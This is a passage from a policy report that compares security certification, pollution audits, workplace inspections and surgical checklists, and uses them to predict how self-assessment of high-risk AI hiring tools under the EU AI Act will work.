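Stricter requirements had almost no correlation with the number of vulnerabilities. They were correlated with less severe ones, but even the strongest correlation explains only about an eighth of the variation in severity. Judging from the published p-values, the severity results are based on roughly 200 products. The correlations also don't control for product type, and a simple device may reach a high certification level more easily than an operating system and have less that can go badly wrong.

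The last row shows why published flaws are a poor measure of security. Janovsky and colleagues report no positive correlations, but they tested only for negative ones. Their p-value of 0.994 for the number of vulnerabilities implies that a test for a positive correlation would have been significant, at about 0.006. Products whose makers commit to fixing reported flaws therefore have slightly more published flaws, probably because those makers are more willing to receive and publish reports.

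The researchers found only two distinct vulnerabilities in certified smart cards, one of them ROCA, because the industry seldom uses the public database. So they had to leave smart cards out of the comparison, although these are among the most strictly evaluated products.

A count also gives every flaw the same weight. Secualive's *NVD Vulnerability Detail* (2017) lists ROCA, which affected perhaps a billion chips, as a single entry with a severity score of 5.9 out of 10, or "medium". In a count, products that few researchers examine will look safer than popular ones, whatever their quality.

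### When the vendor chooses the laboratory

Vendors could not choose who tested their products in the US government's early security evaluations. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) traces this practice to a 1970 report for the US Department of Defense that recommended having experts test each system on behalf of the agency responsible for it. The National Security Agency later did this testing itself. Under Common Criteria, the vendor hires a commercial laboratory and has a reason to prefer one that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner.

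To guard against this conflict of interest, a government body makes the final decision and can revoke the licence of a laboratory that does poor work. Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, and reported that strict laboratories complained of losing business. The penalty may have gone unused because it deters poor work, but the complaints suggest that vendors shop around for lenient laboratories.

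Murdoch and colleagues describe a card payment terminal, the Ingenico i3300, that was advertised as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. Yet a criminal could record customers' PINs by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto a wire inside. Murdoch and colleagues asked for the evaluation report and the laboratory's name but received neither. A licensed laboratory had tested the terminal for a British banking body, without any government certifier taking part.

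This case supports the scheme's defence as much as the criticism, because the step meant to keep laboratories honest was missing. The ROCA flaw is a better test of the full procedure, because the affected chips passed it, but the likely cause there was an omission rather than a lenient laboratory. Submitting chips with planted flaws to several laboratories, as Rahaman and colleagues did with an online shop, would show how much laboratory leniency matters.

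Murdoch and colleagues also warn that a system can be insecure even if one of its parts is certified. The IBM 4758, a device in which banks kept secret keys, reached the highest level of a similar American scheme for its resistance to tampering. But the evaluators had not examined the IBM program that decided who could extract the keys. An attacker could trick that program into joining two weak keys into one that it treated as strong, and then use that key to extract the others.

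### What the EU has kept and changed

The EU has replaced its members' national schemes with a common one, EUCC, which issues certificates under the same Common Criteria standard. It opened in February 2025, and the national schemes had to stop issuing new certificates at the start of March 2026, according to atsec's *One year of EUCC*. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, publishes the certificates and evaluation reports. ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Certificates* lists 74 certificates, many for smart-card chips.

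EUCC gives more attention to what happens after certification. While a certificate is valid, the product is subject to ENISA's rules on monitoring, handling and disclosing vulnerabilities. According to ENISA's *EUCC certification scheme*, a December 2025 amendment changed the rules for certifying a series of related products and for keeping a certificate valid as a product changes. These rules directly address the problem of a certificate covering only one version of a product, although the certificate still describes the particular product a laboratory examined.

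EUCC may protect against conflicts of interest less well than the schemes it replaced. Private companies can now issue certificates, and one in Spain has done so. The company atsec's certification body can issue them even at the "high" level, and it has approved two laboratories belonging to the same group. Certifiers need accreditation, and atsec's also has official authorisation, but a government body no longer makes the final decision on every certificate.

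The Cyber Resilience Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, covers far more products. It sets security requirements for most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must also deal with vulnerabilities throughout a stated support period. This duty continues as the product is updated, so it doesn't depend on a certificate for one version. As adopted, the Act's main duties apply from December 2027.

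Most manufacturers will be able to declare their own compliance with the Act, but some riskier types of product will need an outside assessment. ENISA has invited companies to join pilot evaluations that combine EUCC with the Act. A separate European Commission proposal from January 2026 would make certificates more useful as proof of compliance with other laws, according to Viou (2026), in *EUCC*. That would give vendors more reason to seek certification and to look for a lenient laboratory.

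## What separated the checks that reduced harm from those that did not

A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when polluting factories can no longer choose their auditors. The researchers measured both the honesty of the audits and the pollution itself. Nobody has run an equivalent trial for security certificates.

### The auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with high pollution potential have had to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times, measures pollutants in its air and water, and reports to the state regulator. On paper, an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to audit, and no factory could keep the same auditor for more than three years in a row.

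Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the trial, cost about 40,000. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, inferred that auditors often skipped measurements. Working with the regulator, they randomly chose about half of 473 factories and changed the audit system there for two years.

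Each of these factories had to use an auditor chosen by lottery. The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a common fund, regardless of the results. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate auditors also earned more.

The engineers also rechecked some factories still under the old system. Auditors there reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in smoke, with most readings just below it, but the engineers found that only 41% did. Across all pollutants, auditors reported about 85% of readings within the limits, while the engineers found 56%, so roughly a third of the auditors' passes were false.

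Advance notice of audits can't explain much of the gap, even if some factories ran more cleanly on audit days. Factories in the reformed group also knew their dates, and there the gap shrank from 29 percentage points to about five. The reform therefore cut false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules, so the rules changed how auditors behaved and did not simply attract more honest ones.

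Pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this drop, and limiting their influence reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The drop came almost entirely from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance.

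The regulator's penalties probably explain why, because a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. When the regulator's own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the factory or cut off its power in over 70% of cases. It did so in under 10% of cases when the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much of the effect came from taking away the factory's choice of auditor. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect. After engineers rechecked one of an auditor's clients, that auditor also became more accurate at factories under the old rules. Neither comparison was randomised.

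The researchers also doubt that some of the changes would work alone. Without rechecks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. If factories could still choose their auditors, those known to be lenient would still get business. The trial lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers might start colluding with the auditors. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of about $7,300.

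### Workplace inspections by lottery

Studies of random workplace inspections come closer to isolating the effect of a visit from a government inspector. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that the state had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar ones. Injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The study found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales or drove firms out of business.

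This was not quite a randomised trial. The Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* explains that the researchers didn't have the list from which the state had drawn the workplaces, so they had to find matching firms. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected firms to visit. The Department rates the evidence as moderate, noting that injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections.

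Levine (2012) told Congress that such inspections save employers billions of dollars a year. A later study by the same three researchers suggests more caution. It used records of a federal inspection lottery covering 13,251 dangerous workplaces, mostly factories, warehouses and nursing homes. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports that selection for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over four years. The p-value was 0.07, and the funder called the result "not yet strong evidence".

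*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, the published article by Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), gives a much larger figure of 9%, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years. That figure is the effect of an inspection, whereas the 3% is the effect of being selected by the lottery. Only about 80% of the selected workplaces were inspected, and 24% of those not selected were inspected within three years. Correcting roughly for both raises the 3% to about 5%. The longer period and other choices in the analysis probably account for the rest of the difference. The 3% is the safer estimate of the lottery's effect, because the researchers had specified that analysis in advance.

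Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, also found a benefit, using a different method. The federal programme targeted workplaces whose injury rate exceeded a cutoff, so they compared workplaces just above it with those just below, which should otherwise be similar. They estimated that an inspection prevented 1.6 injury cases per 100 full-time workers, counting cases that led to time off, restricted duties or a job transfer.

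Inspections therefore probably reduce injuries, though it is uncertain by how much. Johnson and colleagues estimate that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would help most, and nearly as many by inspecting those where it expected the most injuries.

### Using a checklist and being told to use one

Surgeons have used much the same checklist in very different circumstances. The World Health Organization's version has 19 items, which the surgical team confirms aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. The team checks, for example, that it has the right patient and gave any antibiotics within the past hour.

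*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports what happened when eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, introduced a surgical checklist. The study covered 3,733 operations before the change and 3,955 after it. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%. Each hospital had a local project leader and the support of its managers. The researchers told the leaders where practice was weak, helped to train staff and visited every site.

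The study had no comparison group, so something else may have improved at the same time. Haynes and colleagues reply that the study took less than a year, too short for an ordinary trend to have such a large effect. People may also work more carefully when they know someone is studying them. Complications fell whether or not a data collector was in the operating room, but staff would have known about the study either way.

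The items on the checklist don't easily explain one hospital's results. For 94% of patients, its teams were already carrying out all six safety steps that the researchers tracked, and that share did not change. Yet its complication rate fell from 11.6% to 7%. The hospital's new team briefings may explain the drop, but so may something unrelated to the checklist.

A larger test came from Ontario, which in July 2010 began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before and the three months after 101 hospitals introduced the checklist, covering more than 200,000 operations. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

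Ontario hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations, but they may not have used it properly. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a mandatory checklist in only 39% of operations. The Harvard researcher Lucian Leape also doubted the Ontario figures in an editorial, which The Hospitalist covered in *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. If these doubts are right, Ontario is a case of decoupling, in which hospitals recorded near-perfect compliance but changed little in the operating room.

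Ontario did not require formal team training, which is another possible explanation, though 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some kind of educational programme and training hasn't always helped elsewhere. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a 2016 review of 25 studies, includes an American hospital study in which deaths did not fall despite team training and coaching. The 2009 study may also have overestimated the checklist's benefit.

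Some of the clinicians who had promoted the checklist in Canada objected to the Ontario study's method and conclusions in an article published by Longwoods, and feared that the study would harm patients. They were not neutral, since one of them had helped hospitals in every province adopt the checklist, but they were right to worry about how people would read the result. The study's confidence interval includes a reduction of up to 20% in the odds of death. If the whole observed difference were real, it would mean about 60 fewer deaths every three months. The study does rule out anything close to the halving that the eight hospitals reported.

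The two studies also covered different patients, but that doesn't explain Ontario's weaker result. In Ontario 61% of operations were same-day procedures, compared with about 10% in the earlier study. Among Ontario patients who stayed in hospital, the death rate still fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%, which was also not statistically significant.

Official programmes can work. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a 2024 review, includes Scotland's national programme, during which surgical deaths fell by 36.6%, although other improvements in care may have contributed. Researchers have also run randomised trials in India and Norway, but the 2016 review criticises those trials. No study has assigned some hospitals to a voluntary checklist and others to a compulsory one, so the effect of compulsion itself is unknown.

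### The cases side by side

The table compares these cases with the technology rules. The column on catching false claims is a judgement, except where it gives a figure.

| Case | What the list covers | Whether claims were true | Who chose and paid the checker | Chance of catching a false claim | Best evidence on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie banners | Consent to tracking | 65% of sites with a reject button tracked people who clicked it | No checker | Low, though anyone can test a site | None; about 15% fewer trackers than expected after the GDPR |
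| Apple's tracking prompt | One advertising identifier | No claim needed; the phone blocks the identifier | No checker | Does not apply | Fewer fraud complaints where more people had iPhones |
| Breach notification laws | Telling people after a breach | Not known | No checker | Not known | 2.5% to 6.1% less identity theft |
| Web accessibility | About half of blind users' problems | 20% to 31% of suppliers' favourable answers were wrong | Suppliers assess themselves | Low; 30% of US agencies almost always verify | One experiment found a benefit at level AA, another found no significant effect |
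| Payment card scans | Not measured | 86% of live shops had a flaw that should have failed them | Merchant | Low until a breach | No comparison of merchants that pass and fail |
| Cyber Essentials | About two-thirds of software flaws fully stopped; phishing not tested | Not measured | Applicant | Higher for Plus than for basic | 92% fewer insurance claims, but the groups may differ |
| ISO 27001 and SOC 2 | Varies by company | Not measured | Company | Not known | None |
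| Common Criteria | What the vendor includes | Not measured | Vendor, traditionally with a government review | Not known | None; stricter requirements went with milder flaws, not fewer |
| Gujarat, old audits | Main pollutants | About a third of passes were false | Factory | Low | Comparison group for the reform |
| Gujarat, reformed audits | Main pollutants | False passes fell by about 80% | Lottery and common fund | 20% of readings rechecked | Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations |
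| Random workplace inspections | Not measured | No claim needed | Government | Does not apply; inspectors visit in person | Serious injuries fell by 3% to 9% |
| Surgical checklist, eight hospitals | Not measured | Researchers recorded all six tracked steps for 57% of patients | Study team | High | Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, with no comparison group |
| Surgical checklist, Ontario | Not measured | Hospitals reported at least 98% use | Hospitals reported on themselves | Low | No significant fall in deaths |

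The clearest pattern is that harm, or something close to it, decreased when outsiders examined what an organisation actually did and the organisation had no say in choosing them. The reformed audits and the workplace inspections both fit this pattern. When organisations reported on themselves or hired their own checker, researchers who tested the claims usually found many of them false.

Part of the pattern comes from what researchers have studied. Four of the rows, from payment cards to Common Criteria, have no sound evidence on harm, so they can't count as failures. Pollution and injuries are easier to measure than stolen data, and governments already kept records of injuries.

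Several cases show that an outside checker isn't always necessary. Apple's prompt seems to have reduced fraud because a refusal takes effect automatically. Breach notification laws seem to have reduced identity theft by giving people information they could use themselves. Scotland's hospitals may be another example.

An outside checker is not always enough, either. A laboratory and a government office both missed the ROCA flaw. Gujarat's auditors had an easier task because they measured the pollution itself. A payment-card security scan tests for conditions that make theft possible, and a thief may exploit one that it doesn't cover.

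An accurate report also has little effect if nobody acts on it. Factories cleaned up where they faced heavy penalties, and French websites added reject buttons after large fines. The eight hospitals improved without threat of punishment, but they had agreed to take part and had leaders who wanted the project to succeed.

Only accessibility and Cyber Essentials have usable estimates of coverage, so the rows don't support a conclusion about it. They also can't show how much it matters who pays the checker. Experiments have isolated the effects of some other features, such as a reject button on the first page of a consent banner. The most important missing evidence is a trial that changes only who chooses the auditor.

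### Do checklists raise standards or displace better work?

Defenders of checklists argue that they make careless companies do at least the basics, though careful ones may gain little. The evidence gives this some support. In Gujarat, the dirtiest factories made nearly all the improvement. In the surgical study, deaths fell from 2.1% to 1% at hospitals in poorer countries, while the fall from 0.9% to 0.6% in richer countries could have been due to chance. Many of the basics were missing before the checklist was introduced, and the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 56% to 83% afterward.

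A minimum standard works only if careless companies can't fake compliance, and they have the most reason to try. Pass rates can also hide progress. After a reform in Gujarat, the worst factories polluted less but mostly stayed above the limit, so a regulator who counted only passes would have concluded that the reform had failed.

Another defence of checklists is that they create written claims, which a regulator can test and a buyer can put in a contract. The American case against accessiBe rested on the company's specific promises about its software. But Gujarat's regulator had years of audit reports and barely used them, because it didn't trust them. Factory owners went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator never followed them up, and lost. Rechecking a sample of the reports made them much more accurate, at a modest cost.

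Checklists may also help staff get money for security. A security manager who can't prove that a breach is likely can still point out that the company will otherwise fail its assessment. This plausibly happens often, and companies under the GDPR did invest more in protecting data than others. The money may not last, though. Some merchants put off security repairs until the month before an inspection, which suggests that checklists help staff get money for passing inspections more reliably than for staying secure.

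Critics reply that checklists take time and money away from better security work. The card standard discouraged some optional protections. Many holders of Cyber Essentials said they would have adopted its controls anyway, so for them the paperwork may have been mostly an added cost. But these examples don't show that companies became less secure overall. Testing that would require following a company's whole security effort before and after it adopted a checklist.

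Ontario's surgical checklist brought little measurable benefit, but it doesn't seem to have done much harm either. The results are a rough test of whether checklists also distract surgical teams from more important work. If they did, more patients should have died, but the study's results make an increase of more than about 3% in the odds of death unlikely. Among the 17 complications in the study, blood clots in deep veins and prolonged use of a ventilator became more common, while unplanned returns to the operating room became rarer. With so many comparisons, chance could account for some of these changes.

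## Predictions for the conformity assessment of high-risk AI

Under the AI Act, most companies that sell high-risk AI systems in the EU will assess their own products. For example, no outsider has to examine a hiring tool before employers start using it. These duties don't apply yet, so we can still use the earlier cases to predict how well they will work and say what would prove those predictions wrong.

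### From classification to CE mark

Suppose a company sells software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. The Act calls this company the provider. Annex III of the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, along with uses in areas such as education, credit and law enforcement.

The provider first decides whether its tool is exempt. A tool on the list is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares for a human assessment. But the European Commission's *Article 6*, which reproduces the rule, shows that a tool that profiles people is never exempt. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically, so software that ranks candidates almost certainly profiles them.

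The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also leave little room for exemptions in hiring. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) explains that a tool may be high-risk even if a human makes the final decision. The law firm Cuatrecasas adds that a tool that gives a specific recommendation doesn't count as preparatory.

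A provider can claim an exemption without anyone's approval, but it must write down its reasons before selling the tool, show them to the authorities on request, and register the tool in an EU database. The Commission wanted to drop the registration requirement, but according to the law firm Cooley, the Parliament and the member states kept it in a simpler form.

If the tool is not exempt, the provider must identify the risks it poses to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and then test the tool. The provider chooses the metrics and pass marks for these tests. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. It also sets no limit on how differently a hiring tool may treat men and women, although discrimination law still applies.

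The provider then compiles technical documentation describing the tool's design, data and test results. It also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for developing, testing and monitoring its products.

The conformity assessment is called internal control, and Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces its steps. The provider checks that its quality system meets the Act's requirements, then reads its own technical documentation to judge whether the tool complies. Finally, it checks that its design process and monitoring plan for the tool match the documentation. It can do all this from its own records, without running a new test.

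The provider of a hiring tool then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the tool, so the mark is based entirely on the provider's own claim that the tool complies.

### When a notified body is needed

Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the only uses listed in Annex III that may need assessment by a notified body. Their providers can choose internal control if they have fully applied harmonised standards. Otherwise they must follow Annex VII, under which a notified body examines the quality system and the technical documentation. The notified body can ask for more tests, and must run its own if the provider's tests don't satisfy it.

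Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, the provider may choose any notified body. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public authority takes the notified body's place.

AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a medical device, is assessed under that product's own procedure, which may involve a notified body. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which amends the Act, clarifies that adding AI to a product does not automatically require a notified body. Manufacturers that can avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards keep that option.

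### The new dates and the missing standards

The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. It delayed the rules for hiring tools and other Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

Many tools will be exempt for longer. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the rules cover a system already on the market by the deadline only if its provider substantially modifies it afterwards. Cooley adds that the provider can keep selling the same model to new customers. Older systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

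The EU postponed the deadlines partly because the harmonised standards were late. A provider that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, so it has less to prove if an authority challenges it. The standards are also supposed to turn requirements like "appropriate" accuracy into criteria an engineer can test.

The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the standards in 2023. They missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and a second that August. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final vote on a standard if an earlier consultation went well, and to deal with any comments in the next version.

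EN 18286, which covers quality management systems, was the only one of the standards ready by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updates. CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. The standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging are not ready yet.

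A published standard gains legal force only after the European Commission checks that it reflects the law and then cites it in the Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

The process has also been criticised for secrecy. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The standards will determine much of what the Act means in practice, and Edelman's work on civil rights law shows the risk of letting regulated organisations help decide what a law means.

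A company can have an excellent quality system and still make a poor product. The first standard to arrive resembles ISO 27001, which certifies how a company manages security rather than how secure it is. Until the other standards are ready, providers will find it easier to prove that they have good procedures than that their tools treat candidates fairly.

### New York's bias audits

The closest precedent for the hiring rules is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tools.

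The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply.

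In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for published audits (*Null Compliance*, 2024). They found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. The law covers only tools that largely determine a decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some may not have used such a tool. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one.

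The search had other limits. Most of the employers came from a list of companies that hire Cornell graduates. Each student searched for up to 30 minutes, though few real applicants would search for that long. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

The published results look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors had told researchers in a related study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that. Some auditors' clients also paid for an audit and then did not publish it.

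An employer whose audit shows bias has good reason to hide it. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while publishing the audit could help rejected candidates sue for more than that.

The audits were often weak. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, which covered about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. Many lacked demographic data on some candidates, and some used "test data" instead of real hiring records. The researchers showed that many tools could fall below 0.8 if the missing candidates were counted.

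For example, suppose 50 more men and 50 more women apply to the employer above without stating their sex, and 30 of the men and 10 of the women advance. The true selection rates are then 80 of 150 men and 50 of 150 women. This makes the impact ratio 0.63, but the audit still reports 0.8.

The city did little to find such problems. New York State's Comptroller audited its enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed what 32 companies published and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The auditors also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department in charge. The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

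Nobody knows whether the law reduced discrimination. Wright and colleagues conclude that its design makes this impossible to find out, because employers can decide they are outside its scope without telling anyone.

### The PIP breast implants

The Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) breast implant scandal shows how a notified body can fail even when it does what the rules require. The German company TÜV Rheinland assessed the French manufacturer's quality system, and that assessment allowed PIP to put the CE mark on its implants. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use.

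Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received PIP implants. A British government review in 2012 found that the implants were at least twice as likely to rupture as other brands, but found no evidence that the silicone was toxic. A French court convicted the company's founder of fraud.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It did not test the implants or look at the business records, which might have shown that PIP was buying far too little medical silicone for the number of implants it made.

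A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, and the case reached the EU's top court. In 2017 the court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to find out whether it did. The court left it to national law to decide when patients could claim damages.

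National courts then reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the patient's claim in 2017, but in another case in 2020 it held that a negligent notified body could in principle be liable to patients. In France, a Paris appeal court found in 2021, more than ten years after the fraud was discovered, that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

The EU later tightened its rules on medical devices and required notified bodies to make surprise visits. The AI Act does not require such visits, although its notified bodies can test a system and examine its training data. PIP committed fraud, which may be rare among AI providers, but a provider can get a CE mark for a weak hiring tool without fraud by following every procedure and choosing an easy test.

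### How many hiring tools will be in the database

By 2 December 2028, a year after the rules start, fewer than half of the hiring tools on sale in the EU will probably appear in the public database, whether as high-risk or as exempt. This prediction is based on New York, where only 5% of sampled employers had published an audit.

The EU's rule should work better than New York's in some respects. It applies to the companies that sell the tools, which are fewer and easier to find than the employers that use them, and it creates one central database. But older tools don't have to register until their providers change them substantially. A provider may also decide that its tool is not for recruitment at all, for example because it only schedules interviews. The provider then has nothing to register, and outsiders face the same problem as in New York.

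The evidence for this prediction is fairly strong, mainly because of the rule on older tools. Researchers could test it by listing at least 100 hiring tools from vendors' websites and searching the database for each. If they found more than half of the tools there, the prediction would be wrong.

### How many providers will claim an exemption

At least 30% of the hiring tools in the database on that date will be registered as exempt, and at least a fifth of those exemptions will be invalid. Anyone will be able to check the first figure by counting the entries. An authority could check the second by requesting the written reasons for a random sample of exempt tools and comparing them with what the tools do.

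The evidence for the 30% is weak. In New York, 23 of 26 employers said the law did not apply to them, but some were probably right, and they did not have to register or explain themselves. The EU's ban on exemptions for profiling may deter many providers from claiming one. Providers who want to avoid the rules may also prefer not to register, which would lower the share of exempt tools even if providers were no more honest.

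There is better evidence that some claims to the exemption will be invalid, though it comes from accessibility. At least a fifth of the favourable answers in the accessibility forms that DeLancey tested were wrong, many apparently through ignorance. The exemption is at least as hard to understand as an accessibility form, and companies save far more work by claiming it.

### Complete files, little testing

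When authorities examine the technical documentation of hiring tools, nearly all of it will be formally complete, but most of it will contain little information about how the tool treats different groups of real applicants. In the first published review of at least 50 files, at least 90% will have an entry under every required heading, but fewer than half will include results by ethnic group from real hiring. The prediction fails if that review appears by the end of 2029 and contradicts either figure.

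The New York audits are the closest evidence. They were often incomplete, even though their only purpose was to measure bias. American federal agencies also scored much better on their accessibility policies than on testing.

European providers may find it harder than American ones to test for ethnic bias, because European employers seldom record applicants' ethnicity and privacy law restricts the use of such data. The 2026 amendment lets more companies use sensitive data to detect bias when strictly necessary, but Orrick notes that it does not create a duty to look for bias.

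The evidence that testing generally lags behind paperwork is fairly strong, but the exact shares are less certain. The prediction could turn out wrong if a standard required results broken down by ethnic group, or if large employers refused to buy a tool without them.

### What independent tests will find

At least 30% of self-assessed hiring tools will fail an independent test of a claim their providers make, such as a stated level of accuracy. This prediction has the strongest evidence, because studies in several fields have found similar error rates. About a third of the passes under Gujarat's old audit system were false, and the accessibility forms were wrong almost as often.

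Testing 100 randomly chosen tools by the end of 2029 would be enough to check this prediction. If the true share were 30%, a sample of that size would very rarely show less than 20%, so a result below 20% would refute the prediction.

Vague claims could also lower the failure rate. A provider that promises only "high accuracy" can hardly fail a test, whereas a pollution reading can be checked against a fixed limit. Testers should therefore report separately the share of tools that make no claim precise enough to check.

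Biometric systems will provide a way to test whether notified bodies make a difference. Once the standards are ready, some providers will assess themselves and others will choose a notified body. Testers could compare how often the two groups' systems fail, since both groups sell similar products under the same rules. Careful companies may be more likely to choose a notified body, so the comparison would probably make outside assessment look more effective than it is. If both groups' systems still failed equally often, the notified bodies would be adding little.

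### What the first large fine will do

Registrations of hiring tools will rise faster in the year after the first fine of at least €1 million against a provider of hiring software than in the year before. This prediction is based on what happened in France, where many websites added a reject button to their cookie banners only after the regulator fined Google and Facebook.

The evidence is moderate because it comes from one country and adding a button is much easier than retesting a hiring tool. Registrations may also speed up or slow down for other reasons, such as providers replacing their older tools. A fairer test would compare hiring tools with education tools, which have the same deadline. But a fine might frighten providers of both, which would hide part of its effect.

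The prediction is wrong if registrations of hiring tools, relative to those of education tools, grow no faster after the fine than before it. If no authority has imposed such a fine by the end of 2030, the prediction will remain untested, and providers will have had three years to learn that the risk of a fine is small.

### Which tools will improve

If the Act makes hiring tools fairer, the worst tools will improve most and the typical tool will hardly change. Factories in Gujarat followed this pattern under a regulator that mainly punished extreme violations. European authorities with few staff would also have reason to start with the worst cases.

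The evidence is weak, since it comes from a single trial in a very different field. Checking the prediction would require independent tests of two random samples of tools, one before December 2027 and one in 2030. If the middle of the market improved as much as the bottom tenth, the prediction would be wrong. The testers should compare the two samples as a whole, because tools that do unusually badly in one test tend to do better in the next by chance.

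Researchers can collect the first sample only before the rules start to change the market. Without it, they will have no baseline for judging whether the EU AI Act reduced discrimination, and they will only be able to count registrations and CE marks.

### Why the Act may do better than these cases

The AI Act gives authorities several powers that New York's officials lacked. It also requires providers to keep collecting data on how their systems perform after they have been CE marked and sold, and to correct any problems. This is an improvement on product security certificates, which cover one version on one date. But a provider of hiring software depends on employers for much of this data, and the 2026 amendment gives smaller companies more flexibility in how they monitor their products.

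Providers must also report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning about them. These include violations of laws that protect fundamental rights, so illegal discrimination by a tool could count. Similar laws that require notification of data breaches seem to have reduced identity theft by a few percent.

However, discrimination by a hiring tool is harder to notice than identity theft, which can show up as strange charges on a bank statement. Rejected candidates seldom learn why they were rejected or how the tool treated anyone else. Enforcement in New York relied on complaints, and Wright and colleagues knew of none in the first months. Incident reports will probably reveal crashes and obvious errors more often than bias.

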